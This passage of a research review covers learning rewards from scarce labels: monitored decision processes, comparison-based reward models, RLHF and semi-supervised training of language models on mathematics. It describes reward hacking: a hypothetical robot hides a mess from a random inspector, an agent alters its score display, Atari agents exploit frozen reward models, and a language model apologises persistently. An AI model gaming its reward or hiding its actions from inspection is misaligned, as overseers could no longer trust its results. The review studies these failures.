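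Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to a broader class of reward models and bounded how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. For episodes of $H$ steps, a model with $d$ effective features, $N_1$ labelled episodes and $N_2$ unlabelled ones, and data that cover the task well, the bound grows like

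$$H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_1}} + H^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_2}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term comes from errors in the reward model, and unlabelled episodes cannot reduce it. The second comes from uncertainty about where actions lead, and it is larger until there are about $H^3$ unlabelled episodes for each labelled one. For episodes of ten steps, that is 1,000 to one. A bound describes the worst case, so the ratio at which labels become the bottleneck in practice could be much lower.

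Later researchers have not settled on one method. Chaudhari and colleagues used zero-filling as their standard way to learn from the states they labelled. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead returns to a reward model and replaces each predicted reward with a lower bound. One reason it gives is that a lower bound on the reward is simpler to find than one on all future reward or on the workings of the environment. Zhang and colleagues also chose a reward model with an uncertainty penalty, following PDS.

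### When the agent can leave the supervisor's sight

In a monitored Markov decision process, the agent interacts with an environment and a monitor. The environment responds to the agent's actions and produces a reward. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward, and can impose a penalty for showing it. It has its own state and may respond to a separate set of actions by the agent. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward, seen and unseen, minus any penalties. In Kazemipour and colleagues' example, the supervisor who leaves the room is such a monitor.

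Earlier work had shown that an agent with a table of estimated rewards, one entry for each action in each state, eventually learns the best policy under four conditions:

- The states and actions are finite or at least countable.
- The agent can keep returning to every combination of environment state and monitor state.
- The reward for every action in every state has some chance of being visible.
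- The monitor shows the true reward or nothing.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaced the table with a neural network, which can estimate rewards for states it has never seen. In its simulated task, a robot waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. A table for this task would need to cover more than $10^{18}$ states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for watering the floor.

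In the first experiment, the robot could reveal its reward on any step for a deduction of 0.2. The best policy is to reveal rewards while learning and then stop. The robot with a reward model did this, and outperformed both a robot that discarded steps with unseen rewards and one that recorded unseen rewards as zero. Recording zeros fails because the robot's own choice determines which rewards it sees. Watering a dry plant earns 1 if the reward stays hidden, but the robot records 0. If it reveals the reward, it earns only 0.8 but records 0.8, so revealing appears worthwhile. The robot that recorded zeros kept revealing its reward at every step, and the one that discarded unseen rewards did so whenever it watered.

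In the second experiment, the robot had no choice and saw its rewards only in the left half of the room, which breaks the third condition above. The task is formally unsolvable because nothing the robot can observe rules out that watering plants on the right is harmful. The robot still watered plants properly in both halves and earned similar rewards in each, because plants looked the same on both sides and the same rule applied to them. An agent that assumed the worst about every reward it could never see would have had no reason to water plants on the right.

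In the third experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling added four cacti to the right half. The robot lost a point each time it watered one, but it never saw this penalty. Its observations encoded cacti differently from plants, yet it watered cacti about as often as plants. The network had generalised from the left half to the right as before, and nothing in the labels showed when this was correct.

To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their cautious method repeatedly draws $N$ of the models and improves the policy's average score under the $k$ models that rate it lowest. They tested "5-of-10" and the stricter "1-of-10" in a botanical garden. The left half had both plants and cacti, so that the robot could learn about each, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. The table shows how often per episode the robot watered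 each kind with a single reward model, and gives the cautious policies' rates as multiples of that.

| Kind of plant | Single reward model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rewards visible | 3.28 | ×1.30 | ×1.29 |
| Ordinary, rewards hidden | 4.13 | ×1.17 | ×1.16 |
| New, code 1-0-0 | 4.01 | ×0.20 | ×0.19 |
| New, code 1-1-1 | 0.10 | ×0.56 | ×0.41 |
| New, code 0-1-0 | 0.01 | ×0.27 | ×0.25 |

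No policy watered the other two new kinds. The robot with a single model watered the 1-0-0 plant about as often as ordinary plants, possibly because that plant's code is the exact opposite of the cactus's 0-1-1. The average of 4.01 for the 1-0-0 plant is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Caution cut that average to about 0.8, while ordinary plants received more water than before.

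This result favors the cautious method, but it depends on the models disagreeing about unfamiliar plants. The experiment also measured only how often the robot watered the new plants, not whether they needed water, and if they did, the cautious robot would have let them dry out.

### The mess under the rug and the altered score

Amodei and colleagues write that hiding a mess under the rug "would be avoided". The cacti example shows how this can fail. The robot's true reward penalised watering the cacti, but the robot had no labelled example of this.

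In a made-up example, an inspector gives 10 points to a clean office and 0 to one with a mess under the rug, while the user looks pleased in both cases. The robot hides a mess in one episode in 100, and the inspector visits a random one in 100. After 1,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that the inspector has seen no hidden mess. A model that has learned to predict 10 points from a pleased user will then reward hiding as highly as cleaning. If the robot starts hiding messes often, random inspections will soon find one, provided they continue as the policy changes.

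The inspector must also find the mess. If the inspector looks under the rug only one time in five, the robot earns an average of 8 points for hiding a mess there. If its honest attempts to clean average 7 because it misses some of the dirt, it would score higher by hiding the mess. More inspections of the same quality would only make the model predict 8 points for hiding with greater confidence.

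Even a perfect inspection is not enough if the model's inputs don't distinguish a clean office from one with a hidden mess. Suppose the inputs show only the user's face and the visible floor, and 10 of 100 inspected offices had a hidden mess. The model will predict 9 points for every spotless floor with a pleased user, whether the robot removed the dirt or hid it. The model needs a record of what the robot did with the dirt, and it must learn from the labels that this matters.

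The altered score display in Amodei and colleagues' proposed Atari test could be a worse problem than a hidden mess, which can at best pass for a clean office. Suppose the display showed the real score, between 0 and 500, in every labelled game. A model that has learned to read the display may predict a return of 9,999 when the agent changes the display to 9,999, about 20 times the return of the best honest game. Capping predictions at the highest labelled return would remove this advantage, but an altered display would still tie with the best honest game.

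If some labelled games include an altered display, the model can learn to use the display to predict reward only when the agent hasn't tampered with it. Labelled-only training avoids the problem because it doesn't reward the agent for what the display shows. Zero-filling with random labels also avoids it, because policies are still ranked by the real score. But both methods give up the faster learning that a good proxy could provide.

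### The test with 10% of the labels

No one appears to have published the simple experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, which provides rewards on a random 10% of episodes. Finn and colleagues instead withheld rewards depending on the condition, Yu and colleagues depending on the data source, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling depending on the place or the agent's choice.

The closest equivalent is in Zhang and colleagues' work on stored data, which uses random labelling as a comparison for their own way of choosing which states to label. They fitted a cautious reward model to randomly chosen states and measured how many labels the agent needed to reach 95% of the return it achieved with every state labelled. The agent needed labels on 2.25% of states in a medium maze, 2.88% in a large maze and 7.06% for a running robot, averaged over 50 trials. In a small artificial task that fitted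 their mathematical assumptions exactly, 132 labels on 4,096 transitions were enough. With the offline method that Yu and colleagues used, labelling a random sample of about 2% of states in the medium maze and 2.4% for the running robot gave 90% of the full return.

These results support Amodei and colleagues' expectation that 10% would be enough in simple tasks. But the percentages are small partly because the recordings are large. They amount to roughly 45,000 labels in the medium maze, 115,000 in the large one and 14,000 for the running robot. Each label also covered a single state, so a random sample drew on far more episodes than it would have if the same number of labels had been used on whole episodes. And because the data were fixed in advance, the agent could not try new behaviour that the reward model had never scored.

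## Later methods that need fewer labels

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the agent never received a numerical reward. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy trained only on the model's predictions, even for clips the person had judged. The procedure was otherwise the one Amodei and colleagues had outlined a year earlier.

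### Comparisons in place of scores

The reward model still outputs a reward for each step. If $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

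If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in one clip and 1 in the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84%. Without this allowance, a single mistake on an easy comparison would distort the model badly.

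Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change this formula's result when the clips are equally long, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level of reward. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to average zero. They also removed early endings from the tasks, because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons by a person were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, though learning was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons computed from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned to play most of them, but never got past the first level of Q\*bert,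 where short clips are confusing to judge. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. The method also worked where no reward function existed, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

One of their experiments tests the original idea directly. They gave the model the true total reward of each clip and fitted it by squared error, as in supervised reward learning. On the robotics tasks, this did much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that regression was difficult. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The weakness on the robotics tasks seems to come from the squared-error fit, since the scores of two clips can be turned into a comparison and the model trained on that instead. Christiano and colleagues also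 found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, which is a separate reason to use comparisons with human judges.

### Why a fixed reward model fails

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played very long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

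Even a model that is right on average can lead to this kind of failure, because training searches for whatever the model rates highest. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 mediocre behaviours worth 10 points each and one good behaviour worth 14, and the model's error on each is random with a standard deviation of 2. The highest-rated mediocre behaviour will have a predicted value of about 15, and about 70% of the time it will be rated above the good one. Labelling that behaviour exposes the mistake, but the policy may then move to the next most overrated behaviour, so labelling has to continue.

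In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs in nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed. When labelling continued, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation, though they saw temporary drops in the score, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

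Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, works in much the same way. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices. It then scores the new responses that the language model writes during training. This is supervised reward learning with comparisons as labels, and it has the same weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model began apologising persistently, and training collapsed.

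*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the policy produces. People compare responses from the original language model, but the policy's responses become less like those with every update. After the first update, the standard method no longer gives a consistent estimate of the reward model, so even unlimited comparisons of the original responses may not lead to the best policy. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model to make it more accurate on the current policy's responses, without collecting new data.

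Other researchers update the reward model and the policy together. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at each training step, using responses from the current policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model on new comparisons and updating the policy. Its researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, but could not make this competitive with the version with a reward model. A simulator made the choices in that experiment, so it provides little evidence about how well people would keep up with a changing policy.

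### Choosing what to label

If labels must keep coming, an agent can save some by requesting only those that would improve its policy. Krueger and colleagues estimate how much the agent's expected return per episode would rise if it knew the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. They call this the value of information, $\text{VOI}(s,a)$, and set the number of queries to

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}(s,a)}{c},$$

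where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $c$ the cost of a query and $k$ a setting for how eagerly the agent asks. With 4,096 episodes left, a cost of 10 and $k=1$, a reward worth knowing at 0.02 points per episode deserves about eight queries. In their experiments, this rule did better than simpler ones in an environment where the agent could not avoid most of the states, because it did not query those. It did worse in another, where it asked too often.

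*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* explains why standard ways of exploring fail completely here. Thompson sampling, a common method, picks a plausible set of rewards and acts as if they were true. The agent therefore has no reason to accept the penalty for querying rewards, so it never learns them. The paper instead proposes simulating many possible futures, including how the agent would use each answer. This takes a lot of computation, because a query is worthwhile only if the agent exploits the answer well for a long time afterwards, and most simulated futures do not include that.

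The paper compares this planner with a simple rule that queries each action in each state the first $N$ times it comes up. On 25 small random tasks, the planner averaged 60.2 points after query costs, and the simple rule 55.7. The planner also scored higher in all four tests that lasted 30 episodes, but the simple rule scored higher in all four that lasted 50, by 42.9 to 32.9 in the largest. In the longer tests, the planner had too many possible futures to search with a fixed number of simulations. The tasks may have favored the simple rule, since a single value of $N$ suited all of them. If some rewards had been much noisier than others, the rule would have queried some too often and others too seldom.

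With large neural networks, researchers usually replace this calculation with a signal that takes less compute. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice in Atari, and it slowed updates to the reward model.

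Neither team established why. One likely reason is that disagreement shows where the reward is uncertain, not where knowing it would help. Three models may disagree about which of two clips shows the better way to lie on the floor, but the answer doesn't matter for a robot that walks well. Choosing the most disputed clips also fills the training data with unusual behaviour, which can leave the model less accurate on common behaviour. Christiano and colleagues called their measure a crude approximation and would have preferred to use the value of information.

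### Fitting the reward model to unlabelled data

Unlabelled episodes can also help to train the reward model itself, which was the second approach on Amodei and colleagues' list. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* with a simulated robot arm. The arm learned from recorded camera images to put an object in a box, insert one, slide one and stack a banana. For each task, they had about 4,000 recorded episodes for fitting the reward model. Between 16 and 47 of these, all successful, had labels marking the timesteps at which the task was complete.

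One reward model was trained on the labelled episodes alone. A second was also trained on all the unlabelled episodes, with every timestep in them marked as a failure. Some of those marks were wrong because the unlabelled episodes included successes, but policies trained on the second model still came close to those trained on the true reward in all four tasks. Policies trained on the first matched them in only one task and were sometimes no better than policies that imitated the successful episodes. Labelling eight times as many episodes improved the first model substantially but seldom brought it level with the second.

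This resembles the zero-filling that Yu and colleagues later tested, except that here the zeros are training data for the reward model. The policy learns from the model's predictions, which can still be high for an unlabelled success that looks like a labelled one. The comparison also put the model trained only on labels at a disadvantage, because its training data contained no failed episodes. Labelling a random sample would have added real failures to that data, so the unlabelled episodes might then have helped less.

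Konyushkova and colleagues found that the policy could learn well from an imperfect reward model, but this depended on the learning algorithm. Their main algorithm partly imitates the recorded actions and uses the reward to decide which ones to favour. D4PG, which does not imitate the recorded actions, learned reasonable policies for two of the tasks from the true reward, but it learned nothing useful in any task from the learned reward.

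Another way to use unlabelled data is to let the reward model label some of it. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied this to comparisons. Their model predicts which of two unlabelled clips a person would prefer, and if it is confident enough, it trains on its own answer as if a person had given it. Such an answer is called a pseudo-label. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\hat y)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat P > \tau)\big],$$

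where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for a comparison, $y$ the person's choice, $\hat y$ the model's choice, $\hat P$ its confidence and $\lambda$ the weight on pseudo-labels. The last factor is 1 when the confidence exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999. By the comparison formula, 99% confidence requires a gap of about 4.6 between the predicted total rewards of the two clips.

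Training a model on its own answers, or pseudo-labels, makes it separate good from bad behaviour more sharply. SURF also crops the clips before training on them, so the model must give the same answer for slightly different stretches of the same behaviour. When a robot arm had to open a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, had needed 2,500 in earlier work. On a walking task, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped separately, and SURF's advantage was greatest with only 50 or 100 comparisons.

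These savings in labels may be smaller with real people, because the comparisons came from a program that used the true reward and never made a mistake. Pseudo-labels also contain no new information about what people want. If the model is confident that an office with a mess under the rug is clean, training on that answer reinforces the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier tried semi-supervised training of their reward model in Atari and found no significant improvement.

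### Language models with few known answers

When a language model learns mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts a problem and a program checks its final answer against a known one, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Labels are scarce in a different way here, because problems are plentiful but finding their answers may require an expert. An attempt at a problem without a known answer is an unlabelled episode.

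The method in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to supervised reward learning. The researchers had a small language model attempt 200 problems with known answers, marked each attempt right or wrong, and trained a second copy of the model, the verifier, to predict the mark. The first copy then attempted 100,000 problems without known answers, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the attempts that the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

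| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled, plus all 100,000 unlabelled attempts | 25.6% |
| 200 labelled, plus the 34,731 attempts judged correct | 27.4% |
| 200 labelled, plus the 2,911 most confidently judged correct | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

Most of the gain came from discarding doubtful attempts. This filter is a crude version of the uncertainty weighting that Amodei and colleagues wanted, since it gives each attempt a weight of either 1 or 0.

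The saving in labels is smaller than it looks in the table, because Kato and colleagues used another 500 problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, more than twice as many as they trained on. The test had only 500 problems, so the gain of 3.5 points over 200 labels amounts to 17 or 18 problems. The researchers also used fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of attempts, rather than reinforcement learning, so the policy could not search for attempts that fool the verifier. They suggest using the verifier as a reward model in reinforcement learning, which would test whether the policy learns to fool it.

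*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning without a learned reward model. For a problem without a known answer, the language model makes several attempts, and each attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. This works as long as the most common answer is usually right. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training makes that answer more common. Models trained only on these rewards can collapse.

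TRAPO uses the labelled problems to decide which majority votes to trust. Over the course of training, it records the share of attempts that are correct on each labelled problem and the share that agree with the majority on each unlabelled problem. It then trains on the unlabelled problems whose records have the highest cosine similarity to the average labelled record. If that average rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, an unlabelled problem that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999, and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 has a similarity of 0.71.

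The following results are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training problems | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | Verified rewards | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | Verified rewards | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TRAPO | 45.6% |
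| 45,000 labelled | Verified rewards | 45.5% |

Simply adding rewards for unlabelled problems to the verified ones gained at most 0.6 points, and with majority votes the result was 39.2%, slightly below labelled-only training. With TRAPO's selection, the 3,000 unlabelled problems gave 3.2 of the 3.7 points that labelling them would have given. The selection can still fail, because a model that grows more confident in a wrong answer produces the same rising record as one that is learning the right answer. Yang and colleagues found that problems with similar records tended to have higher accuracy, so this failure was not typical.

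A stronger language model can supply the missing rewards instead. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask one whether a smaller model's reasoning is correct and turn the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{T}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $T$ controls how sharply the reward changes with the judge's confidence. Rewards below a chosen threshold become zero. With $T=1$, a judge that assigns a probability of 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" produces a reward of 0.8. The smaller model trains on a weighted combination of verified rewards for labelled problems and the judge's rewards for unlabelled ones.

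This raised accuracy over verified rewards alone by 5 to 10 points for models with fewer than a billion parameters and by about 1.5 points for one with 6.7 billion. Shen and colleagues found that verified rewards made training on the judge's rewards more stable. The labelled problems do not train the judge, so if it consistently accepts a certain mistake, only the part of the training that uses those problems can counteract it. The method also needs a judge that is better at mathematics than the model in training, and such a judge may not exist for the strongest models.

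More recent methods again use the labels to learn what a correct attempt looks like. *GeoMin* (2026) models how the features of correct and incorrect attempts at labelled problems differ, and uses this to judge which self-generated rewards are reliable on unlabelled problems. It outperformed the strongest earlier methods by 4.1%, and with 10% of the labels it did better than training with all of them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds active querying, which chooses the unlabelled problems to send for annotation, and uses pseudo-labels for the others. *DE-Venus* (2026) combines these steps by selecting problems before training, constructing weak rewards for those without answers, and refining the rewards as the policy changes.
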